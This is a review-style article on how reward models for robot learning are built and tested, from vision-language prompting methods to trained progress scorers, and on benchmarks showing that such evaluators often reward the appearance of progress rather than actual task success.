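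GVL uses the percentage of a task completed as a stand-in for what the user wants. It defines the ideal percentage in a good demonstration as the share of time that has passed. So if an arm spends 40 steps reaching for a handle and 10 pulling it, the task is 80 per cent complete before the drawer has moved. This definition suits tasks that progress in clear stages. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it suits wiping or stirring less well, because the same scenes recur.

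### The probability of "True"

GVL needs a model that can follow a long prompt and produce sensible numbers for dozens of images. Smaller open models often can't, although they may understand the video. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, therefore avoid asking for a number. Their prompt shows the video and states that the robot's movements complete a given task, then asks whether the statement is true. The system doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next token, and the reward after t frames is

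r(t) = log P("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

To track progress over time, the system repeats this for longer and longer opening segments of the video. It then rescales each video's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, both for plotting and for computing VOC. The table shows two imaginary attempts to open the middle drawer.

| Share of the video seen | P("True"), success | Rescaled | P("True"), failure | Rescaled |
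|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.004 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |

After rescaling, the failure looks at least as good as the success, and both have a VOC of 1. The original probabilities, 0.50 and 0.005, separate them. So Chen and colleagues use the rescaled scores only to study progress within one video, and use the original probabilities to compare videos.

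They compared TOPReward with GVL on demonstrations from 33 collections of robot videos.

| VLM | VOC with GVL | VOC with TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B (open) | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

With Qwen, TOPReward scored slightly higher than the 0.84 of Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data. The lower result with Gemini may come from the prompt format. Google's interface formats every prompt as a chat, and doing the same with Qwen lowered its VOC from 0.95 to 0.50 on another set of videos. Because formatting can have such a large effect, the method needs testing again with every new model. Some companies also don't reveal token probabilities, so the method can't be used with their models.

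Chen and colleagues also paired videos with the wrong instructions, because high VOC on successful demonstrations could just reflect the length of the video. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, so the typical probability of "True" fell from about 19 per cent to 0.6 per cent. This shows that the score depends on the instruction as well as on how much of the video the model has seen. An earlier version, which measured how probable the words of the instruction were after the video, worked less well. The researchers suspect this is because an apple in the scene makes the word "apple" likely even if the robot never peels it.

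To detect success, they combined the rise in the score with a yes-or-no question about the full video. This combined measure would rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94 per cent of the time with the smaller Qwen model and 97 per cent with the larger one. They had chosen "True" over other words because its probability differed most between successes and failures, so the method used some labelled attempts, although they did not train the model on them. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) also uses an unmodified VLM, but only to verify success.

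Chen and colleagues tested the reward on real robots the way GVL was tested, by using it to weight the steps of demonstrations. Weighted imitation scored higher than ordinary imitation on all six tasks. The score for placing a doll in a box rose from 7 to 10 out of 10, while the score for putting a pen in a cup rose only from 5.67 to 6.33. With ten trials per task, each difference is uncertain, but the consistent improvement across tasks is encouraging.

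TOPReward assumes that the robot has met the user's aim if the model's output indicates that it has completed the instruction. "Open the middle drawer" doesn't mention the cup on top of the chest, so the model may well answer "True" even after the arm has knocked the cup over.

### Describing the video before judging it

The instruction can also bias the model's output. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, but asked it to reward the robot for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that measured how much the picture changed between frames, so any movement would have earned reward. The researchers call this confirmation bias and found that GVL and TOPReward are also biased towards success.

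The D&A (Describe & Assess) method separates observation from judgement. The vision-language model first lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. In a separate call, it describes what the robot does to them without being given the instruction. Another call then receives the instruction and the description. It writes down what the scene should look like when the task is complete, and scores each moment from 0 to 1 against that criterion.

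The parts depend on one another. Memmel and colleagues used a benchmark of good, clumsy and failed attempts to measure how well the final scores matched the true ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. A direct question scored 0.49, and adding the written criterion raised this to 0.56. Hiding the instruction as well lowered it to 0.46, because the descriptions often left out the object that mattered. Adding the list of objects raised it to 0.63. The choice of model also mattered, as it had with CLIP. D&A scored 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon.

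A real robot also learned from these scores by trial and error. It was told to put the fruit in a bowl, but at first it kept picking up a toy ice cream cone and succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. After about 90 minutes of training on D&A's scores, it succeeded every time. The method is slow and costly to run. The judging step also uses only the written description, so a drawer that is two centimetres short of fully open may get full marks if the description calls it "open".

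## How are reward models for robots trained, and do robots learn from them?

Training a vision-language model on robot videos should make it better at judging robots' attempts at a task, but the videos need to include both good and bad attempts. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection pooled from many laboratories, holds about a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot, nearly all showing success. Laboratories make such recordings for robots to imitate, so they have little reason to keep the failures. But a reward model has to score robots that are still learning, which fail most of the time.

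### Later frames count as better frames

Demonstrations come without scores, so developers usually base the scores on each frame's position in the video. Frame t of a successful video with T frames gets the label t/T, and the model learns to predict that number from the frames and the instruction. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains its reward model this way. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that a later frame in a successful episode shows more progress than an earlier one.

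This is roughly true of a smooth demonstration, although a slow reach for a drawer handle can count as most of the task, as with GVL's percentages. The label also keeps rising if the person steering the arm pauses, or fumbles the handle and tries again. Progress can also be hard to judge from an image. After training on videos from 24 sources, Wu and colleagues' progress model still had an average error of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 before training. Even so, giving more weight to the steps it scored highly improved imitation learning on all four of their real-robot tasks.

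A network can also predict t/T by counting frames. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues give their model the position of only the first frame. When they marked every frame's position, the model's scores correlated more closely with the order of frames in new demonstrations (0.85 instead of 0.79). But the model became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (0.71 instead of 0.82), and this ranking matters more for training a robot.

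### Making failures out of successes

ReWiND creates setbacks by playing part of a video backwards. It picks a random frame i and adds some of the preceding frames in reverse order, so the label falls from i/T as the video runs back. If a robot has just gripped a cup, the rewound video makes it look as though the robot dropped the cup. ReWiND also pairs videos with unrelated instructions and labels every frame of these pairs 0.

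*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) keeps the videos running forwards and changes the instruction or the ending. A vision-language model describes a successful video, language models propose other instructions that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all, and a vision-language model then discards faulty examples. In the paper's example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The video counts as a failure under the instruction to clean the pot, but earns partial credit under the instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. *RoboReward* also cuts episodes short while keeping the original instruction.

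RoboReward gives each episode one score, based on its final state:

- **1:** nothing relevant to the task has changed.
- **2:** there is a small but insufficient change towards the goal.
- **3:** there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
- **4:** one minor requirement is unmet.
- **5:** every requirement is met.

The table shows how the two methods might use a 50-frame demonstration of opening the middle drawer.

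| Training example | Label | What the label assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole video, frame by frame | Rises from 0.02 to 1 | Later frames are better frames |
| Frames 1 to 48, then back to 42 | Rises to 0.96, then falls to 0.84 | A setback looks like progress in reverse |
| The whole video with "water the plants" | 0 throughout, or 1 out of 5 | Work on one task is no progress on the other |
| The whole video with "open the middle drawer and take out the spoon" | Perhaps 3 out of 5 | The language model can tell major requirements from minor ones |
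| The first 45 frames, with the drawer half open | Perhaps 3 out of 5 | The missing frames contained something the task needed |

Artificial failures made by rewinding videos differ from real ones. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey of robot reward models that a real setback, such as a dropped object, still unfolds forwards in time. When a video of a hand pulling a drawer open is rewound, the hand pushes the drawer shut along the same path, whereas a real drawer might slip from the gripper and roll back on its own. Rewinding still helped ReWiND, whose correlation with the true ranking of attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56 without it.

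### Learning new tasks with ReWiND

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether ReWiND could teach a simulated arm eight tasks for which it had no demonstrations. They had trained the reward model and a starting policy on five demonstrations of each of 20 other tasks, and had also trained the reward model on about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. After 100,000 steps of practice, the typical success rate was 79 per cent, about twice the rate with the next best reward model. Robots that received only a bonus for success hardly ever succeeded, so learning the tasks depended on the progress scores.

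The researchers then gave a pair of real arms an hour of practice on each of five tasks, such as folding a towel. The average success rate rose from 12 to 68 per cent with ReWiND, but only from 8 to 10 per cent with the best alternative from the simulator tests. ReWiND did not supply the whole reward, because the robot also received a bonus when a person signalled that it had succeeded. The person also reset the scene after each attempt. ReWiND did not help policies that confidently carried out the wrong task, partly because the training method kept them close to their starting behaviour.

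### Five levels of success

Lee and colleagues chose a five-point score after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict from a video either success or failure, progress as a continuous number, or progress on a five-point scale. They then trained robot policies with these predictions as rewards. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the learned success-or-failure score worked much worse.

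The simulator's true reward was itself binary, so robots can learn well from a binary reward if it is accurate. The difficulty was training a model to predict it. A binary label is the same for a near miss and a complete failure, so it probably gives the model less to learn from in each video. The researchers preferred five levels to a continuous score because people can apply discrete levels more consistently.

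They also tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to better robot policies. They took versions of the model from different stages of training, measured each one's average error on new episodes, and trained policies with each until learning levelled off. The correlation between accuracy and the policies' success was 0.83. This supports testing reward models on recorded videos before using them on robots, since video tests take far fewer resources. But all the versions came from the same vision-language model and there were few tasks, so the correlation may be weaker across different kinds of models.

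### Comparing 22 models

For the full dataset, Lee and colleagues combined demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment with RoboArena, a collection of real policy tests in which people had scored both successes and failures. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 scored episodes. They compared these with 20 other models on 2,831 episodes. These episodes had different task descriptions, and people had checked their scores. The table shows, for some of the models, the average error in points on the five-point scale.

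| Model | All test episodes | RoboArena episodes only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B ranked first, but only slightly ahead of GPT-5 mini, and the general models date from 2025. Accuracy also varied widely with the robot and the scene. Gemini 3 Pro had an average error of 0.37 on one group of episodes and 1.49 on another, and RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot.

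Training the 4B model without the artificial failures raised its overall error from 0.85 to 1.45, but slightly lowered its error on RoboArena, from 0.81 to 0.80. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, covers too few situations, and that the artificial failures fill the gap. But the test's failures outside RoboArena were also artificial, so the model may have learned partly to recognise swapped instructions and shortened videos. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains no natural failures from the other robots.

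The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward models. Each reward model gave one score at the end of every attempt. In a third condition, a person instead gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
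| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so RoboReward and the person differ by only two trials on the drawer task. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, is much larger. On the monkey task, the robot learned almost nothing from that model's rewards.

### Robometer: comparing whole attempts

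Real failures are hard to use with progress labels. If an arm grips the handle, loses it and gives up, nobody has an obvious number for each frame. But it is easy to say that a successful attempt was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use this to learn from failures without scoring every frame. They collected more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people, including many failed attempts, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to make three predictions:

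- **Progress:** how far the task has advanced in each frame, using t/T as the label for demonstrations.
- **Success:** whether the task is complete, with a label of 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for the others.
- **Comparison:** which of two videos fulfils the instruction better.

Training minimises the sum of the errors on all three. The comparisons need no human raters, because the system builds pairs whose order is already known. It pairs a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task, a video of the right task with one of another task, or a normal video with a rewound copy. Each video in a pair has eight frames, so that length doesn't reveal which is better. The comparison labels assume that every demonstration is better than every recorded failure, and the success labels assume that the task ends with the recording. Some operators kept recording after they finished,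 so the researchers looked at ten videos from each source to find where the task ended.

They tested the effect of each part on new recordings from three institutions. Kendall's τ measures how well the model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when the model's ranking is unrelated to the correct one.

| Training | Agreement with frame order (VOC) | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's τ) |
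|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Comparisons and real failures doubled the ranking score but hardly changed the value-order correlation (VOC), so measuring only VOC would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

On a real robot, Robometer supplied the rewards and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. In about 45 minutes, the success rate for putting a bowl on a table rose from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on, it rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. However, the experiment used RoboReward's scores during attempts and to detect success, although Lee and colleagues had designed them for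 completed episodes. On long tasks, Robometer may miss a brief but important event because it receives only a sample of the frames.

### Robo-Dopamine: scoring the change between two states

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, train a model to compare two moments of one attempt. It receives the instruction, images of the start and the goal, and images of the "before" and "after" states from several cameras. It then predicts a number between −1 and 1, called a hop. If Φ is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, the label for the hop is

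H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) for a step forward

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before for a step back

Going from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining progress, so H is 0.5. Going back from 0.7 to 0.4 loses three-sevenths of the progress the robot had made, so H is −0.43. The system calculates total progress by applying the hops in sequence, and this scaling keeps the total between 0 and 1 even when the predictions are wrong. To limit accumulated errors, it averages the result with two direct estimates, one measured from the start and one from the goal.

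The progress labels still depend on time, but only within each stage of a demonstration. People mark the frames where one stage ends and the next begins, and each stage counts for an equal share of the progress. If they mark the frame where the arm grips the handle, reaching counts for half of the drawer task, however long it takes. These labels are accurate only if all stages matter equally and later frames within a stage are better than earlier ones.

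The robot's reward is 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95, plus the shaping term γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Because this term is potential-based, it doesn't change which policy is best. In a test on three tasks, replacing it with the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cut the success rate from 85 to 41 per cent. With discounting, the plain difference rewards the robot for staying in a state of high progress, and the robots tended to stop before finishing the task. But even the potential-based term preserves only the best policy for reaching the 0.95 threshold, and the same model estimates whether the robot has reached it. If the model wrongly scores a half-open drawer at 0.95 or higher, shaping will help the robot learn to leave the drawer half open.

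In Robo-Dopamine, Tan and colleagues fine-tune the reward model on one human demonstration before training on a new task. Across eight real tasks, robots then succeeded 95 per cent of the time after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. Robots with only a success-or-failure reward succeeded 68 per cent of the time, though they also used a different learning algorithm. In ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal (81 and 80 per cent), but Robo-Dopamine needed about 30 per cent fewer attempts to get close to them.

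Some of the model's accuracy comes from using several cameras. It correctly judged the outcomes of 93 per cent of 180 real attempts, but with a single camera it got 84 per cent, the same as GPT-5. A later version, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), also uses the history of the attempt and is trained on artificial failures and recoveries.

### RECAP: learning from recorded outcomes

A robot's own successes and failures can also show which of its actions helped. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence for improving a large robot policy through practice. Human raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, and the team combines their judgements into a single label of success or failure. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure.

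A value function then learns to use the camera images and the instruction to predict the total reward still to come. In attempts that succeed, this total is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is how much better the next few steps went than the value function predicted. Suppose it predicts that the arm needs 40 more steps to open the drawer, and five steps later it predicts 30. The advantage is −5 − 30 + 40 = 5, because the predicted number of steps left fell by ten in only five steps. If the arm had fumbled and the prediction were still 40, the advantage would have been −5.

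The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad. Each has a text label, which is "positive" if the action's advantage was above a threshold. After training, the policy is given the "positive" label so that it produces better actions. When an expert takes over to correct the robot, RECAP labels the expert's actions positive without checking them. This assumes that experts' corrections are always good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their quality varies.

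Within a single successful attempt, RECAP's targets rise steadily with time, just as t/T does. But the value function is trained on many attempts, including failures. If half the attempts with a poor grip on the handle fail, a poor grip gets a low value even late in the video. The prediction therefore depends on the current robot's skill, and a more skilful robot might recover easily from the same grip. The reward also penalises every extra step, so it favours a fast success over a slow and careful one. *ValueFormer* (2026) replaces the step count with stages of the task.

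RECAP roughly doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and about halved the failure rate. The improved policy made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In another test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts without expert corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. It learned this stricter standard from the success labels, so the raters largely determine what a robot learns through RECAP.

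The value function can also memorise the attempts it trains on. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, a large value function memorised its training attempts and was no better than chance on new ones. The researchers instead used a smaller value function and trained it for less time. Its labels marked 72 per cent of the frames in successful attempts as positive, but also 48 per cent of those in failed attempts. *SimPT* (2026) attributes the risk of memorisation to RECAP's use of the same recordings to train the value function and compute the labels. SimPT's refined labels improved a real robot's performance at plugging in an Ethernet cable.

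## Do robot reward models detect success or only the look of progress?

Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. It also gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the arm holding the toy monkey above the towel. People can easily spot such mistakes in a video, but the most common measure of a reward model's quality, value-order correlation (VOC), is a poor indicator of how often they happen.

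### A clock with a perfect score

Researchers normally compute VOC, which compares a model's scores with the order of the frames, on successful attempts. In these attempts, the task advances as time passes, so a model can do well by tracking either progress or time. For example, a model that always correctly measures how far a drawer is open and a model that only reports how much of the video has passed can both do well.

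| Video | Scorer | Scores at five equally spaced moments | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer opens fully | Accurate | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 1 |
| Drawer opens fully | Clock | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 1 |
| Drawer opens, then rolls shut | Accurate | 0, 50, 100, 50, 0 | 0 |
| Drawer opens, then rolls shut | Clock | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 1 |

On the successful video, VOC can't distinguish the two scorers. On the other video, it scores the clock higher. Liang and colleagues included such a clock as a control in their survey of robot reward models. The clock never received the video, but its VOC was 1.000, compared with 0.929 for the best real model.

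A high correlation can also hide many local mistakes. *UR-VC* (2026) describes a method that corrects time-based progress labels for a robot handling cloth. When the gripper slipped and new wrinkles appeared, the corrected label fell while the time-based one kept rising. The method found setbacks in 13.4 per cent of frames, but its labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, partly because it keeps its corrections small. A model could miss all those setbacks and still have a high VOC.

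*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings in which progress does not always increase with time. After the same initial error, the robot either carries on, corrects the error, or tries to correct it and fails. Some models' scores rose while a video played backwards, or went back up after a failed correction. Even models that estimated progress well often failed to recognise a successful correction.

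### Four ways to look successful

Liang and colleagues' benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, appeared in November 2026. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under the control of learned policies, so the failures happened naturally. Annotators marked when the robot met each requirement of a task and when it lost one again, which gives a reference score that can fall as well as rise. The benchmark concentrates on four cases in which appearance and success differ:

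- **Motion without effect:** a robot makes a watering motion but doesn't water the plant.
- **Broken constraint:** a robot puts a product neatly into the wrong basket.
- **Achievement later lost:** a robot puts a book back on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over.
- **Decisive view missing:** a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera shows only the drawer's front.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised ones, seven general vision-language models (VLMs), and one model that chooses among fixed answers. They checked, at one-second steps, whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the reference. The reference changed at 17,381 steps and fell at only 1,702 of them. Always predicting a rise would therefore be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than any of the 27 evaluators.

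A better test is how well an evaluator detects falls. Precision is the share of its predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that it predicts. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 for detecting falls with a single camera, at 0.37. When it received the frames in order, 74 per cent of the falls it predicted were real, but it found only 24 per cent of all real falls. The table shows some of the other results, including Kendall's τ, which measures how well the final scores rank attempts at the same task.

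| Evaluator | VOC | Ranking of attempts (τ) | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| *General VLMs, frames in order* | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| *Specialised evaluators* | | | |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
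| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The strongest general VLMs detected falls better than any specialised evaluator, but smaller general VLMs such as Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse than most specialised evaluators. Among the specialised evaluators, RoboReward had one of the highest VOCs and the lowest F1. In about a third of pairs of specialised evaluators, the one with the higher VOC was worse at detecting falls.

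Specialised evaluators were better than general VLMs at noticing objects in the wrong place. General VLMs detected falls in progress after a dropped object much more often than their overall rate of predicting falls would suggest, but barely more often after a wrong placement. Robometer did exceed its overall rate after wrong placements, but like every specialised evaluator, it missed at least half of those falls. Liang and colleagues point out that a dropped object is an obvious setback, but an object set down neatly in the wrong place can look like a success if the evaluator doesn't compare the scene with the instruction. In the basket example, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion.

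The evaluators responded very differently when a robot lost progress. When the shelf fell, five of the nine lowered their scores to 0.05 or less, but VLAC-Cut's final score was higher than its score before the accident. Across the benchmark, Robometer detected 55 per cent of such setbacks, VLAC-Cut 15 per cent and RoboReward none. These percentages are uncertain because the 66 setbacks came from only seven attempts.

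### Good rankings from unreliable steps

Final scores were much more useful. In 28 tasks where the robot completed more in some attempts than in others, the attempt with GPT-6.1 Sol's highest final score was the most complete 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. The researchers also ranked all the attempts and kept the top tenth. All the attempts kept using Robometer's scores were full successes, as were 93 per cent of those kept using RoboReward's, compared with 47 per cent of a random selection. RoboReward was among the best models at filtering attempts even though it was among the worst at detecting falls.

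Part of the reason is that attempts usually differ much more than neighbouring moments do. Suppose a score has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the drawer opens by 5 per cent each second. Two successive scores will then be in the wrong order about 36 per cent of the time. The same errors would reverse the order of an attempt that ends with the drawer fully open and one that ends with it 40 per cent open only about once in 90,000 comparisons. On the benchmark, the median specialised evaluator predicted a fall in progress at a quarter of the steps where the task was advancing.

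The final score also doesn't have to reflect setbacks that the robot has since corrected. If the drawer slips and the arm opens it again, an evaluator that missed the slip can still rank the attempt correctly. Another problem is that RoboReward gives only five grades, so its output stayed the same at 73 per cent of the steps. Having so few grades does little harm when the aim is to separate successes from clear failures.

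Final scores can also be unreliable. Liang and colleagues counted a failed attempt as falsely credited if it scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. Among 34 failures with ineffective motion or broken constraints, the false-credit rate was 3 per cent for Flora-Rewarder, 6 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 per cent for Robometer. It was 50 per cent for VLAC-Cut, the specialised evaluator with the best F1 for falls, and 56 per cent for TOPReward.

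### When the camera misses the outcome

In 36 per cent of the benchmark's videos, the view doesn't fully show whether the robot has done the task. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the bottle-opener attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera. The attempt succeeded, so the low score is misleading. Given only the wrist view, the model would do better to abstain by reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

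None of the 27 evaluators had a way to abstain. The evaluation also included 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task. When general VLMs compared two images at a time, six of the seven predicted progress at 55 to 99 per cent of the steps. However, the prompt required them to choose between "closer" and "further" even when the evidence was ambiguous, so these predictions don't show that the models can't recognise missing evidence. When the same models received all the frames in order, they kept their scores nearly constant. That was sensible, but it counted as an error because the task was advancing out of view.

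Liang and colleagues found only one existing method with something close to an abstention option, ProgressLM. It can answer that a question is unanswerable, but it does so when the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, not when the camera misses the outcome. More cameras can supply the missing evidence. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments at a time on 205 recordings with three synchronised cameras, its F1 for falls rose from 0.35 with the main camera to 0.51 with all three.

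### Disagreement with human judges

People also care about how a robot completes a task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, with GPT-5 as GVL's VLM, on 723 tasks from RoboArena. Each task had two to six attempts, which a person had scored from 0 to 100. The researchers summed each model's rewards over each attempt and counted how often the totals ranked two attempts in the same order as the person's scores. Guessing would be right half the time.

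The three models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle sixties for pouring and turning objects, and to 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. The figures for tool use come from only 47 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing. Adding up rewards may also have lowered agreement, since a slow attempt can collect moderate scores for longer than a quick one.

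In two videos, a robot seemed to make steady progress towards the goal but did the task badly, and models still rewarded it. In one, the robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In the other, the robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate and spilled some beside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

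Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions, based on the human evaluators' comments, made little difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, where the mistakes were often obvious, such as grasping the wrong object. They didn't help with tool use.

For harder tasks, the researchers also had to include a reward for each moment of the failed attempt in the prompt. Nobody had labelled these, so they had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept the scores whose totals matched the human preference. Adding these scores for the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, even on pouring and tool use. In one video, GVL's reward now fell sharply when the robot dropped a wiper. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain might be smaller on tasks with no recorded failures.

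### Missing failures or a badly posed question?

Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failure data, because a model that has seen mostly successes has little chance to learn what separates a good pour from a bad one. Adding real failed attempts to Robometer's training improved its ranking of new ones, which supports this explanation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge in *ROBOMETER* that the model may still miss rare or subtle failures outside the main patterns in its training data.

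Memmel and colleagues attribute the problem more to how the VLM is questioned, because naming the task biases it towards reporting success. Their D&A method, which hides the instruction while the model describes the video, needs no failure data. They tested it on 54 recordings, half of them failures. With Gemini 3 Flash, agreement with the correct ranking was 0.44 for a direct question and 0.67 for D&A, while Robometer scored 0.56. They designed both the method and the test, which measures only the ranking of whole attempts.

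RRM-Bench-1K also shows that how well a model detects falls depends on how it is asked. Gemini 3.8 Flash's F1 for falls was 0.24 with GVL's shuffled frames, 0.31 with frames in order and 0.33 when it compared two frames at a time. Comparing two frames generally caught more real falls but also produced more false alarms. The prompts for the general VLMs explicitly warned against assuming that later frames show more progress, but the best F1 was still only 0.37.

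Training on more failure data doesn't always make a model better at detecting failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. All five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the models they started from. RoboReward 8B, for example, scored 0.62.

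The type of failure data may explain this. Many of the specialised models learned from failures that researchers had staged or constructed, often from a single source, but three-quarters of the failures in FailBench happened naturally, as when a peg stopped just short of its hole. A model can learn to recognise how researchers construct failures without learning to recognise failure itself. FailBench therefore casts more doubt on training with narrow or artificial failures than on Tian and colleagues' call for varied real ones.

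Some errors come from what the video shows. In FailBench, models did well when the outcome depended on a visible movement, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on precise contact between parts. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that models also missed brief events and gave partial credit when an object was only close to its goal. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash pick out the region of the image that would decide the outcome, then judge the enlarged region. This raised its balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgements but introducing 160 new errors.

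Tian and colleagues reply that people watching the same videos can judge many of these attempts correctly, so missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. That is convincing for a toppled bowl or spilled nuts, but less so for a peg hidden by the gripper. The strongest evidence that the question matters is that changing it improves the same model without any training. The strongest evidence that failure data matters is that results on tool use improved only when the prompt included both a real failure and a judgement of when it went wrong. But adding these examples to the prompt changed the question as well as the data, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from each.

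### Uses the evidence supports

The case for using these models is strongest when they select the best of several finished attempts or filter recordings for later training. Both uses need only a reasonable ranking. The best evaluators clearly beat random choice, but TOPReward did worse than chance on RRM-Bench-1K, selecting the most complete attempt only 38 per cent of the time.

Monitoring a robot as it works is riskier. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested a system in which one model gives commands to a robot policy and a success detector decides when to move on. The researchers added errors to the detector. An error rate of 10 per cent did no harm, but more frequent false reports of success sharply reduced performance, probably because the system moved on to the next command too early. Missed successes did less damage. The added errors were random, and real detectors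 may repeat the same mistake for longer. On FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash misjudged roughly one attempt in four, and models tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous, which is the more harmful kind of error for monitoring.

Training a policy on step-by-step scores demands the most from a reward model, because the policy can learn to exploit any behaviour that the model wrongly credits. But robots have learned real tasks from several of these models in an hour or two, so a reward doesn't have to be right at every step to be useful. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measured progress accurately. There is therefore better evidence for short training runs with an independent check of success than for long runs that rely on the model's scores alone.

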